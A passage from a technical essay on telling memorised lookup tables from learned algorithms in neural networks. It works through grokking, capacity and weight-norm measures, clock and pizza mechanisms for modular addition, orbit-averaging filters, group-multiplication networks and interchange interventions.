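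Song and Ye also trained smaller networks, which come closer to a real use of the criterion. The task was division modulo a prime, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For p = 113, there are 12,656 valid pairs, and the networks trained on half of them. At 0.785 bits per parameter, storing the answers to that half would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that answered nearly all pairs correctly, both seen and unseen, had slightly fewer parameters than that. Song and Ye take this as a sign that training found solutions more compact than the data. The evidence is arguably stronger than this comparison suggests, because a table that also covered the unseen half would need about 110,000 parameters.

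This is still not a proof, because it assumes that training doesn't store correct answers much more densely than random ones, except by using their structure. The rate of 0.785 is what training achieved on random answers, and 55,000 weights of 32 bits have room for the whole table twenty times over. The assumption seems reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the count.

Networks somewhat larger than this had enough measured capacity to memorise the training answers, but they did well on the unseen pairs as soon as they did well on the training pairs. Song and Ye had expected them to memorise first. Only networks above a larger size grokked, memorising first and generalising later. The small arithmetic networks don't follow the pattern Morris and colleagues described in language models, which is to memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise.

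Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. The time a network takes to memorise random answers depends mainly on what fraction of its capacity they would fill. By their fitted formula, answers that fill 5% of the capacity take about 21 passes through the data, and answers that fill 50% take about 3,100. A large network therefore memorises quickly, while a small one reaches the general solution before it has finished memorising. For ten primes, Song and Ye estimated the network size at which memorising and generalising take equally long. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the sizes at which grokking began, but they were typically about 48% too high. If this account is right, a network can have room for a table throughout its training without ever containing one.

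### Weight norm

One way to avoid the problem of unused capacity is to measure how much of the network a mechanism uses. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) does this with the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay penalises a large norm during training. The paper calls a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits, and so confident answers, with a small norm.

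The lookup-table network uses three weights of 1 for each pair, which shows why the sum of squared weights should grow with the number of pairs memorised. Leaving out the −1 in each neuron, this sum is about 11,500 for the 3,830 training pairs and 38,307 for all 12,769 pairs, and the correct answer gets a logit of 1 in both cases. A mechanism that calculates the answer by addition uses the same weights however many pairs it has to answer.

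The experiments agree with this. The researchers varied the number of training examples and the strength of weight decay in training runs where only one mechanism was present. To produce logits of a fixed size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when there were more examples, while the generalising networks needed the same norm. This gives a simple account of grokking, in which weight decay gradually favours the mechanism that needs a smaller norm for the same logits. It also implies that, at some training set size, the two mechanisms should need about the same norm. In at least 6 of 200 runs, training ended with middling accuracy on the unseen examples, which the researchers call semi-grokking.

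The norm is seriously flawed as a test for a finished network because it can change while the function stays the same. If we multiply the two incoming weights and the bias of −1 of one neuron in the lookup-table network by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10, ReLU passes the factor of 10 through and the outgoing weight cancels it. Every answer stays the same, but the neuron's squared weights now add up to 200.01 instead of 3. Janati and colleagues point out a much larger freedom of this kind in transformers without normalisation layers, where we can re-express the values passed between layers in different coordinates and adjust the matrices that write and read them to compensate.

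Weight norm is therefore informative only about networks that weight decay has pushed towards a small norm during training. Even then, a single trained network has only one norm, while the finding was about how the norm changes with the size of the training set. Interpreting that one norm would require training similar networks on random answers and checking whether the original network needs a much smaller norm than they do.

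### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set, avoids the problem of rescaling. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed largely by Sumio Watanabe. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this theory to grokking.

For a trained network, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of nearby weight settings whose loss (the error that training reduces) is at most ε higher. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in each of d directions, the set is about √ε wide in each of them, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss adds nothing to λ, so 2λ is roughly the number of parameters that matter. The rescaling by 10 moves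 the weights in such a direction, so it leaves λ unchanged.

The coefficient is also a kind of description length. Specifying the weights precisely enough to keep the loss within ε takes about λ × log2(1/ε) bits, so halving ε adds about λ bits. Weights that could take almost any value need almost no bits, which is why a network with 226,000 weights might have a short description by this measure.

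From the definition, we would expect the coefficient to grow with the number of answers in a network that stores them one by one, since each answer depends on its own weights. In a network that calculates the sums, the same weights have to be right for all the answers, so adding examples should change the coefficient much less. Measuring this is harder, because researchers can't calculate V(ε) for a real network. They instead estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly around their trained values and recording how much the loss rises, and the estimate depends on how far and how fast the weights wander. As with weight norm, no particular value separates a table from an algorithm, so we would still need to compare the network with others trained on random answers.

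### How size grows with the domain

Choi proposes looking at a system's size over a growing family of domains. He defines the density of a system as log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description. A system memorises if C grows along with N, and it "knows" its domain if N grows without limit while C stays fixed.

A table with m entries of b bits each has a density of log2(m) / (m × b), which falls towards zero as the table grows. Choi contrasts this with long multiplication, estimating that the 10 × 10 multiplication table and the rules for carrying take about 800 bits in total. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 6.6n, so the density is about 6.6n / 800. It passes 1 at about 121 digits and keeps rising. Paper for the working doesn't count towards C. This resembles Levesque's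 view of when to credit someone with adding.

Choi accepts an odd consequence of this definition, that a circuit for adding two n-bit numbers computes sums but doesn't know addition. The circuit needs a number of gates proportional to n, and the logarithm of the number of input pairs is 2n, so the density stays constant as n grows. Choi links this to the distinction in complexity theory between uniform computation, in which one program handles inputs of every length, and non-uniform computation, which allows a different circuit for each length.

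But every computer processor adds with a circuit of fixed width, and it seems wrong to place such a circuit closer to a table than to a program. A standard adder consists of one small circuit, which adds two digits and a carry, repeated n times. Choi defines C as the length of the program and data required to specify the system. The small circuit and the number n should then be enough, and n takes only about log2(n) bits to write down. The density would rise without limit as n grows, and the adder would count as knowing addition. Choi gets the opposite result by counting gates. Whether the adder counts as knowing addition therefore depends on whether C is the number of parts or the length of the instructions for building them.

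N has a similar problem. For a single logic gate, Choi counts the two possible outputs, 0 and 1, but for multiplication and the adder he counts pairs of inputs. If outputs are counted, a program that tests whether a number of any length is even has only two, so its density never grows and it would not count as knowing what an even number is. Counting inputs throughout would fix this example, but it would change the definition.

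For a network trained on addition modulo 113, the domain is fixed, so Choi's criterion is inconclusive and the network falls into the same class as a logic gate. We can still apply the idea to networks of the same design for larger and larger p. The design above has 197,120 + 256p weights, because only the parts that read in numbers and write out logits depend on p. The table has p² entries. At p = 113, the network is 83 times bigger than the table in bits. By p = 1,301, the table takes about 17.5 million bits and the network's 530,000 weights take 17.0 million. If a network of this design got every sum modulo 1,301 right, it could not contain the full table, even if it used every bit of every weight to store answers.

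This would be a much firmer conclusion than any estimate of bits per parameter, but it would apply only to the network for 1,301. The network for 113 has different weights, and it had room for its table. Someone could reasonably infer that training found the same kind of solution in both cases, particularly if the networks in between behaved similarly, but the size of the larger network doesn't prove it.

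### Functions without structure

All of these tests depend on finding a description shorter than the table, but some functions have no such description. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with about 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They traced the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total, but could not explain how these layers perform it.

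They came to think that this failure was to be expected. In what they call pure memorisation, past examples don't help with a new one, except by showing which answers are common. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell us which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A mechanism that calculates its answers has meaningful intermediate steps, such as the angles in the network that adds by rotation. In pure memorisation, no property shared by many inputs helps to determine the answer, so the intermediate steps have no such property to represent. The researchers argue that the only complete explanation of such a network is the list of its answers.

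On a finite domain, each neuron in any network, including the one that adds, can be described as a table that gives its output for every input, and the logits are sums of these tables. But a neuron's table in the adding network may have a shorter description, for example as a wave that repeats across the grid, while a neuron in the athlete network might respond strongly to one basketball player and weakly to one baseball player for no reason that applies to anyone else.

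This is awkward for the working definition of an algorithm, which relies on shared operations. The 50,000 neurons are shared, because each can contribute to the answers for many athletes. Sharing neurons lets the network store a list but doesn't make the list shorter.

Size would not have revealed that these layers hold a table, either. Even with eight sports to choose from, the 1,500 answers would take only 4,500 bits, about one for every eleven neurons. The layers also do other work, so most of their capacity has nothing to do with athletes. Like the arithmetic network, they are far larger than the table in question.

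Matching athletes to their sports is probably not pure memorisation either. The researchers chose the task because it seemed close to that, but the last part of an athlete's name allows a somewhat better guess than chance, and the name's cultural origin may be a clue to the sport. They describe tasks like this as memorisation with rules of thumb. Their example is English plurals, for which the shortest description is probably the rule "add s" and a list of exceptions such as "child".

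## Symmetry: whether the system uses what the task leaves unchanged

The rule "add s" shortens the list of English plurals because it treats thousands of words alike. Addition modulo 113 also treats many input pairs alike. Adding any number t to the first number and subtracting it from the second leaves the sum unchanged, and this links exactly the pairs that have the same sum. A change of input that leaves the answer unchanged is a symmetry of the task, and the inputs linked by such changes form an orbit.

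The pair (20, 30), for example, shares its orbit with (21, 29), (50, 0) and (51, 112), which all give 50. Each orbit contains 113 pairs, one for each value of t, and there are 113 orbits, one for each answer. A system that uses this symmetry should treat all the pairs in an orbit alike at some point before it answers. That point is hard to specify, because a table also gives them all the same answer.

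### A table with one entry per orbit

All the pairs in an orbit have the same answer, so a table needs only one entry per orbit. This reduces the table from 12,769 entries to 113, which take about 800 bits.

But a machine with this table first has to find its input's orbit. The natural label for an orbit is the sum that all its pairs share. Given 100 and 50, the machine would add them modulo 113 to get 37, then look up entry 37, which contains 37. The addition would therefore happen before the lookup. The machine could instead slide every pair along its orbit until the second number is 0, but sliding (100, 50) to (37, 0) also means adding 50 to 100. It could also keep a list of which pair belongs to which orbit, but this list would have 12,769 entries again.

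Some symmetries work differently. The earlier half table relies on a + b = b + a, and a machine finds the right entry by checking which number is smaller. Comparing two numbers is a different task from adding them, so this symmetry does save half the entries, but the table still does nearly all the adding.

### The clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found in their network. For each k, the network places a and b on a circle at angles wa and wb, combines them into the point at angle w(a + b), and scores each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)).

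The clock adds the two angles, which puts the whole orbit of 113 pairs that sum to 50 at the same point on the circle. Whatever the network does next is therefore the same for all of them.

Combining the angles requires multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), which a ReLU neuron can't do directly. Zhong and colleagues reasoned that attention does the multiplying, because the proportions in which it mixes the two inputs depend on the inputs. They therefore also trained a network with these proportions fixed, this time on addition modulo 59. It still learned to add, but by a different procedure.

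### The pizza

With fixed proportions, the network can only average the two points, but this is nearly enough. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 (since 16 o'clock is 4 o'clock), and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 o'clock through the centre to 8 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name "pizza".

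The network still has to treat the two ends of the line as one answer. Doubling the hour does this, because twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16, which is 4 again. In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

and the MLP layer has to turn the angle w(a + b)/2 into w(a + b). It can do so without multiplying, because |cos x| − |sin x| is roughly equal to cos 2x, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value. The logits come out as roughly

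|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two numbers. The second is the clock's logit. In the orbit of pairs that sum to 50 modulo 113, with k = 1, the first factor is 1 for (25, 25), about 0.18 for (0, 50) and about 0.014 for (53, 110). The right answer still has the highest logit for all three pairs, but for the last the margin is so narrow that a small error would change the result. On a twelve-hour face, 5 and 11 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

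Several circles make up for this, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the largest circle in the network with fixed attention, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the network with ordinary attention got every sum right. The researchers also measured how strongly each logit responds to small changes in the points for a and b. In the pizza algorithm these responses should be the same, because the network uses only the average of the two points. Their similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

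This 2023 account was incomplete from the start. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks in the main experiments arranged numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

### Why symmetric outputs are not the test

The lookup-table network gives all 113 pairs in an orbit exactly the same logits, while the pizza network's logits vary within every orbit. A test that counted a system as an algorithm whenever its outputs respected the task's symmetry would therefore accept the table and reject the pizza. The opposite test would reject the clock, whose outputs are as symmetric as the table's, and accept a table that stored a pizza network's logits.

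Measures that researchers use to classify networks have the same limitation. Zhong and colleagues defined distance irrelevance as the variation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 in their pizza network and 0.85 in their clock network. In a perfect table the correct logit doesn't vary, so the measure is undefined. With a little random noise added to every entry, the value would be close to 1 and the table would count as a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained on modular addition. A noisy table for addition modulo 31, one of the paper's moduli, would score about 0.98. This is no reason to think that those networks are tables. The measure can separate clocks from pizzas among networks that use circles, but it can't show that a network uses circles.

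*Grokking Can Be Steered* also shows how similar the two formulas are. The clock's waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial pizza logits, and the pizza's waves explain the same share in artificial clock logits. This share is 8/π², because |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2. So a good fit to one formula is weak evidence against the other. A better test is to add the pizza's waves to the clock's and see whether the fit improves. The improvement was 0.19 for artificial pizza logits but never more than 0.0012 for the trained networks, about the same as for noise.

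A network can average its inputs, as the pizza does, and still produce outputs that look more like the clock's. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained transformers with fixed attention, the kind that should learn the pizza. In the network they analysed most closely, the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits, but the clock formula explained 98%. They traced the difference to weaker waves in the same neurons at twice the main frequency. These waves add a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which raises the right answer's logit where the pizza is weakest and so largely evens out the result across pairs. If the term has a strength of 0.42, for example, the factor that multiplies cos(w(a + b − c)) stays between about 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, instead of ranging from nearly 0 to 1.

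### Is there a clock at all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They start from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is usually the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. They then ask what shape the 59 × 59 input pairs form in the space of inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. If each neuron's two waves have the same phase (they start at the same point in their cycle), the pairs form a filled disc, which is the pizza's shape. If the phases are independent, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the pairs cannot form the clock's shape, a circle with all pairs of equal sum at one point.

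They checked this on Zhong and colleagues' published networks. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the shape was a disc. The supposed clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which had been thought to distinguish pizza networks. Networks that keep the two inputs separate until the first layer formed a torus.

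This is strong evidence about what enters the first layer of neurons, but the two networks still differ. The logits of the supposed clock network depended much less on a − b, so the difference must arise later in the network. The correction that Yip and colleagues found is one possible cause. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the network of Nanda and colleagues still starts with angles and ends with cosines, but it doesn't rotate one number by another in between.

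*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats all these procedures as versions of one, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together determine its remainder after division by 15. Since 113 is prime, it doesn't split into smaller moduli like this. But each frequency still sorts the possible sums roughly, by placing some of them close together on its circle, and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate.

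The dispute matters less than it may seem for deciding whether a system is a lookup table. In the disc, all the pairs in an orbit lie on one line through the centre, at different distances from the centre. The line determines the answer, and the distance affects only the confidence. So a system can use the symmetry of addition even if its internal values differ between pairs in an orbit.

### Averaging over orbits

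A common way to show that a network uses the sum of its inputs is to filter its internal values. Janati and colleagues studied such a filter on transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They treated each of the 128 numbers in the final internal state, from which the last weights compute the logits, as a pattern on the 113 × 113 grid of inputs (a, b). Any such pattern is a sum of waves that repeat k times along one side of the grid and l times along the other. The filter keeps only the constant part of the pattern and the waves with k = l, which depend only on a + b.

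The filtered states gave exactly 100% accuracy in all 43 cases where the network had solved the task. It is tempting to conclude that these networks had learned to add. But the filter itself groups the inputs by their sums. Moving along an orbit changes the wave exp(2πi(ka + lb)/113) by a factor of

exp(2πi(k − l)t/113).

If k = l, this factor is 1 for every t, so averaging over the orbit leaves the wave as it was. Otherwise, the 113 values of the factor are evenly spaced around a circle and average to zero. Keeping only the addition waves is therefore the same as replacing each state h(a, b) with the average over its orbit:

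(1/113) × Σ h(a + t, b − t), summed over t = 0, …, 112.

The last layer is linear, so averaging the states has the same effect as averaging the logits. The filtered logits for 100 + 50 are therefore the average of the network's logits for all 113 pairs that sum to 37 modulo 113. The filter doesn't use the right answers as labels, but it groups pairs by their sum, which already requires solving the task.

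Janati and colleagues demonstrated this with the artificial memorizer described earlier, which stores only the training pairs. Before filtering, it got 79 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right, because all their logits were zero, the software broke ties by choosing the answer 0, and 79 of the pairs happened to sum to 0. After filtering, it got all 8,939 right, because each orbit contains about 34 training pairs on average, and averaging over an orbit gives the right answer a logit of about 0.3 and every other answer 0. On four other random splits, it got 68 to 81 right before filtering and all 8,939 after. The chance that a random split leaves any orbit without a training pair is less than 3 in 10^16.

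Janati and colleagues conclude that high filtered accuracy "alone leaves the learned algorithm unidentified", and this applies to their own measurements. After 3,000 training steps, one of their networks got 0.30% of the held-out pairs right, while its filtered accuracy over the whole grid was 95.14%. The network may already have had an adding mechanism whose output was obscured by noise, or it may have had only a partly filled table, with the filter doing the adding.

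### Moving the frequencies

One control kept the strength of the addition waves but moved them to other frequencies. Accuracy fell to 2.64%, whereas it should have stayed high if any set of waves that depend on a + b were enough. Scrambling the phases of the waves brought accuracy below 1%. Taken alone, these results suggest that the networks rely on particular frequencies in a particular arrangement, as an adding mechanism would.

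But the memorizer also fails the control, answering about 3% of held-out pairs correctly after the frequencies move. This is because each stored answer is a sum of waves that all peak at the right c. A wave of frequency k peaks where c equals the sum s, but after a move to frequency k′ it peaks where c equals s × k′/k (modulo 113), which differs for each wave. The waves then no longer reinforce one another at the right answer, whether a network calculated them or someone wrote them into a table.

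Getting the right answers from a few frequencies also doesn't rule out a lookup table. Janati and colleagues built a second memorizer that scales each stored answer according to how many training pairs share it. When they filtered its logits to keep only the constant part and one frequency, accuracy was 100% for each of the 56 frequencies on all five splits. The filtered logits were (1 + 2 cos(w(s − c)))/113, which is the clock's formula apart from a constant and a scale. Someone who looked only at these logits would therefore mistake the table for a clock.

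Removing the addition waves instead of keeping them does separate the trained networks from the memorizer, because the memorizer keeps its training answers. But it doesn't separate them from a complete table:

| Intervention | Trained networks | Memorizer of 3,830 pairs | Complete table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the addition waves | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the addition waves | 1.3–1.5% | 30% | 0.9% |
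| Move them to other frequencies | 2.6% | about 3% | about 3% |

The complete table's logits are already the same along every orbit, so the filter leaves them unchanged, and removing the addition waves leaves a constant. A network that has stored all 12,769 answers would therefore do as well on these three tests as one that adds.

Nanda and colleagues ran a better test, in which they removed only the five frequencies that their network used. The network's performance fell to chance. A plain table would still make no mistakes, because it spreads its waves equally over all 56 frequencies. Without those five, its right answers would still get a logit of about 0.91 and no wrong answer would get more than 0.09. The test therefore rules out a plain table, but not a table that copies the network's logits. By the proof given earlier, no test on the logits could rule out such a table.

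### Tests on unaltered internal states

The tests that avoid this criticism don't regroup the inputs before looking at the result. Janati and colleagues fitted a new linear decoder, a set of weights that reads the answer from the network's final state, using only training pairs. They then applied it to the unaltered states of held-out pairs. It got 99.40–100% of them right in networks that had learned to add, 0.02–1.12% in networks that were still memorising, and 0.04–0.23% at the start of training. The decoder can succeed only if the states of held-out pairs resemble those of training pairs with the same answer, and the test applies no filter that could create that resemblance.

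They used this test on networks that had learned to add and then suddenly lost their accuracy during further training. A decoder fitted to the states of five such networks still got 98.20–100% of held-out pairs right, so the states had kept the information and the fault was in the last weights. In a second check, they combined the states from after the damaging update with the last weights from before it. Held-out accuracy was 91–100%, compared with 1–66% for the updated network.

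Janati and colleagues also tried to repair the averaging test by averaging only over held-out pairs other than the one being tested. The memorizer then has only zeros to average, while the trained networks scored 98–100% just before their collapse. They still consider this a weaker test than the decoder, because the averaging still supplies the grouping by sum.

These tests depend on a record of which pairs the network trained on. After exhaustive coverage no pairs are held out, but a tester can still fit a decoder to some pairs and try it on the rest. This works if the tester chooses the right layer. In the lookup-table network, every pair has its own neuron, so a decoder fitted to 3,830 pairs has no information about the neurons for the others and would do no better than chance. A decoder fitted to the same pairs one step later, at the logits, would get everything right, because the stored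 answers to 100 + 50 and 99 + 51 are identical. The final state of a transformer is only one step from the logits, and a table could store such states directly.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured the shape of unaltered states, but at an earlier point in the network. In the neuron layer of the lookup-table network, any two input pairs are equally far apart, whether or not their sums agree, so the layer has no disc or torus. Someone could still build a table that stores a point on a disc for each pair. To detect this, a tester would have to go back another step and examine how the network gets from the two separate numbers to the point.

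### Groups: representations or cosets

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. A harder example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters. For any rearrangement t, replacing the pair (a, b) with (at, t⁻¹b) leaves the product ab unchanged, because t and its inverse cancel, so the 14,400 pairs form 120 orbits of 120 pairs each. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on a random 40% of these pairs and tests them on the other 8,640.

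Researchers have given two accounts of how small networks learn S5. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed in 2023 that they use representations, which assign each rearrangement a matrix so that multiplying matrices combines the rearrangements. The network would multiply the matrices for a and b, then give each candidate c a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the matrix is then the identity. For modular addition the matrices are rotations in the plane and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the proposed algorithm generalises the clock.

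Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons whose inputs take only a few values, each shared by a block of rearrangements called a coset. The even numbers and the odd numbers are a simple example of cosets, and S5 also divides into even and odd rearrangements.

A typical neuron helps determine whether the product ab moves object 1 to place 5. Suppose b acts first and moves object 1 to place m. The product then moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when a moves the object in place m to place 5. The neuron receives one number that depends only on where b moves object 1, and another that depends only on which place a sends to place 5. Training sets these numbers to values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, with opposite signs for a and b, so that they cancel exactly when the two places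 match. A nonzero total is evidence that ab does not move object 1 to place 5. There are 25 such questions, one for each pairing of object and place, and their answers together identify the rearrangement.

In 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, the corresponding group for six objects, more than 99% of neurons varied less within cosets than overall. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of the numbers for a alone reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas reversing the signs for both a and b left it at 100%, as we would expect if only cancellation matters. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect a mismatch in either direction, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The representation account does not predict this improvement.

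They also argued that cosets explain most of the evidence for representations. The logits correlate with the traces of matrices, but the number of cosets that ab and c share also correlates with those traces. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, +1 for even rearrangements and −1 for odd ones.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that each side had described real properties of the same neurons. One representation of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, which each rearrangement shuffles. A neuron's input depends only on where a rearrangement sends one of these vectors, so it can take only five values, which produces the cosets. The input is also a combination of the entries of the representation's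 matrix. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form.

Their account also explains why networks learn this representation more often than another one of the same dimension. The smallest set of vectors that the other representation permutes has ten members, compared with five for this one, so a complete mechanism needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

When the mechanism is complete, the logits respect the task's symmetry in each input separately. Multiplying a by g on the left moves the whole pattern of logits to the answers multiplied by g. A plain table has this symmetry perfectly too, so the outputs again cannot be used to tell the two apart, and the evidence for the account must come from the weights. When Wu and colleagues tried to turn the account into a proof of accuracy, they found that it held for only about half of the 100 networks they had trained. All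 100 had both the representation property and the coset property, so knowing what each neuron responds to was not enough to know how the neurons combine.

They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. Passing those tests is therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it first appeared. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training leads individual neurons to specialise in particular components of the representations of any finite group.

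### Tasks without a useful symmetry

A task's symmetry can be hard to see. Earlier researchers trained transformers on modular multiplication and reported that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. But multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every non-zero number is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. These exponents are called discrete logarithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains the networks' method as a clock on these logarithms. Someone who looks for waves along the usual order of the numbers will miss this method.

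Other tasks are less regular. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* also trains networks on the commutator a⁻¹b⁻¹ab, which is the identity exactly when the rearrangements a and b give the same result in either order. For ordinary multiplication in S5, each answer comes from exactly 120 pairs. For the commutator, 840 pairs give the identity and no pair gives an odd rearrangement, so the pairs can't be divided into equal-sized orbits, one for each answer.

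In a sense, though, every function on a finite domain has symmetries, because we can always shuffle the inputs that share an answer. Averaging over those inputs would improve a memorizer of random answers just as it improved the memorizer of sums, provided the memorizer had stored at least one input for each answer. So we can learn something about a system from a symmetry only if we can describe the symmetry without using the answers. "Add t to one number and subtract it from the other" is such a description. For the athletes and their sports, the shuffles that preserve every answer exchange basketball players with each other and baseball players with each other, and we can't describe them without the list of who plays what.

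The absence of such a description doesn't show that a system is a table. The grid filled with the digits of π probably has no such description, but a system could still calculate its entries.

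## Reuse of intermediate results across inputs

Reuse is a broader criterion than symmetry, because inputs can share a step without having the same answer. For example, a program that prints the digits of π computes them all from the same running total of a series, which saves work even though no symmetry links one digit to another.

### Adding two-digit numbers

Column addition of two-digit numbers is a simple example. A full table of sums for numbers from 00 to 99 has 10,000 entries, one for each pair. Column addition needs only two small tables. One gives the units digit and the carry for each of the 100 pairs of units digits. The other has 200 entries and gives the rest of the answer for each of the 100 pairs of tens digits, with and without a carry. For 47 + 38, the units table turns 7 and 8 into "5, carry 1", and the tens table turns 4, 3 and a carry into 8.

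Each of these 300 entries is used in many sums. The units entry for 7 and 8 is used in 100 of them, one for each pair of tens digits. A carry arises for 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits, because a first digit d reaches ten only with the d largest second digits, and 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45. So the tens entry for 4, 3 and a carry is used in 45 sums, and the entry for 4, 3 and no carry is used in 55.

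The criterion requires the system to compute an intermediate result with fewer possible values than there are inputs, and later steps to use that result in the same way for all inputs that share it. For example, the carry in addition is either 0 or 1, and the tens step treats a carry of 1 the same way whether it came from 7 + 8 or from 9 + 1.

Taken literally, however, this criterion also admits a lookup table. In the lookup-table network for addition modulo 113, the neuron for 100 and 50 has the same setting, 0, on 12,768 inputs. The answer has only 113 settings, and the printing step handles every 37 the same way, whichever inputs produced it. Neither kind of sharing saves any work. A stricter version of the criterion is to write out each step as its own table and count the entries. If the steps together need fewer entries than the whole function, the system gains something by reusing values.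 The column method passes because its steps need 300 entries, while the whole function needs 10,000. A lookup table followed by a printing step fails because it needs 12,769 + 113 entries, while the whole function needs only 12,769.

The result depends on how finely we divide the system into steps. The machine that adds two numbers and then subtracts 113 if necessary has 12,769 possible inputs to its addition and 225 possible totals, so it fails if we treat the addition as one step. It passes if we look inside the addition, which works digit by digit. Counting entries is harder for values that vary continuously, such as the angles in the network that adds by rotation, because we first have to decide how to round them.

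### Circuits and formulas

Computer scientists distinguish Boolean circuits from Boolean formulas by whether they can reuse intermediate results within a single calculation. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute AND, OR and NOT on yes-or-no values, and one gate's output can feed any number of other gates. A Boolean formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. If a formula needs the same intermediate result in two places, it has to compute it twice.

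Suppose we want to know whether an odd number of 64 switches are on. For two switches x and y, the answer is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which takes four gates. A circuit can pair up the switches, then pair up the results, and so on, using 63 copies of these four gates, or 252 gates in total. A formula can't reuse a result, and x and y each appear twice, so each doubling of the number of switches requires four copies of the smaller formula instead of two. The formula for 64 switches has 5,460 gates and reads the switches 4,096 times. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no formula made of these gates can read them fewer times. Many computer scientists suspect that the gap between circuits and formulas is vastly larger for some other functions, but nobody has proved it.

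A formula can still be much smaller than a table. The table for 64 switches has 2^64 entries, or about 18 quintillion, because it lists every input separately, whereas each gate in the formula works on every input. Circuits and formulas both reuse their gates across inputs, which separates them from tables. Circuits also reuse a value several times while handling one input, and formulas don't. In two-digit addition, the tens and hundreds digits of the answer both depend on the carry from the ones digits. A circuit computes this carry once and a formula computes it twice, but neither stores the 10,000 answers a table would need.

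### Swapping the carry

An interchange intervention tests whether a system uses an intermediate value such as the carry. The experimenter runs the system on two inputs, replaces the value in one run with the value from the other, and lets the run finish. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms inside networks, gives the example of 17 + 25, which has a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't. If a column adder working on 17 + 25 receives the carry value from 30 + 47, it should answer 32 instead of 42.

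This is a good test because neither sum equals 32. Suppose a lookup-table network has one neuron for each of the 10,000 pairs. Only the neuron for 17 and 25 fires in one run, and only the neuron for 30 and 47 fires in the other. Depending on which neurons the experimenter swaps, the network answers 42, answers 77, scores both equally, or scores every answer 0. It never answers 32, because no neuron that stores 32 fires in either run. The test works even if the network has already seen every pair, since it needs no new inputs.

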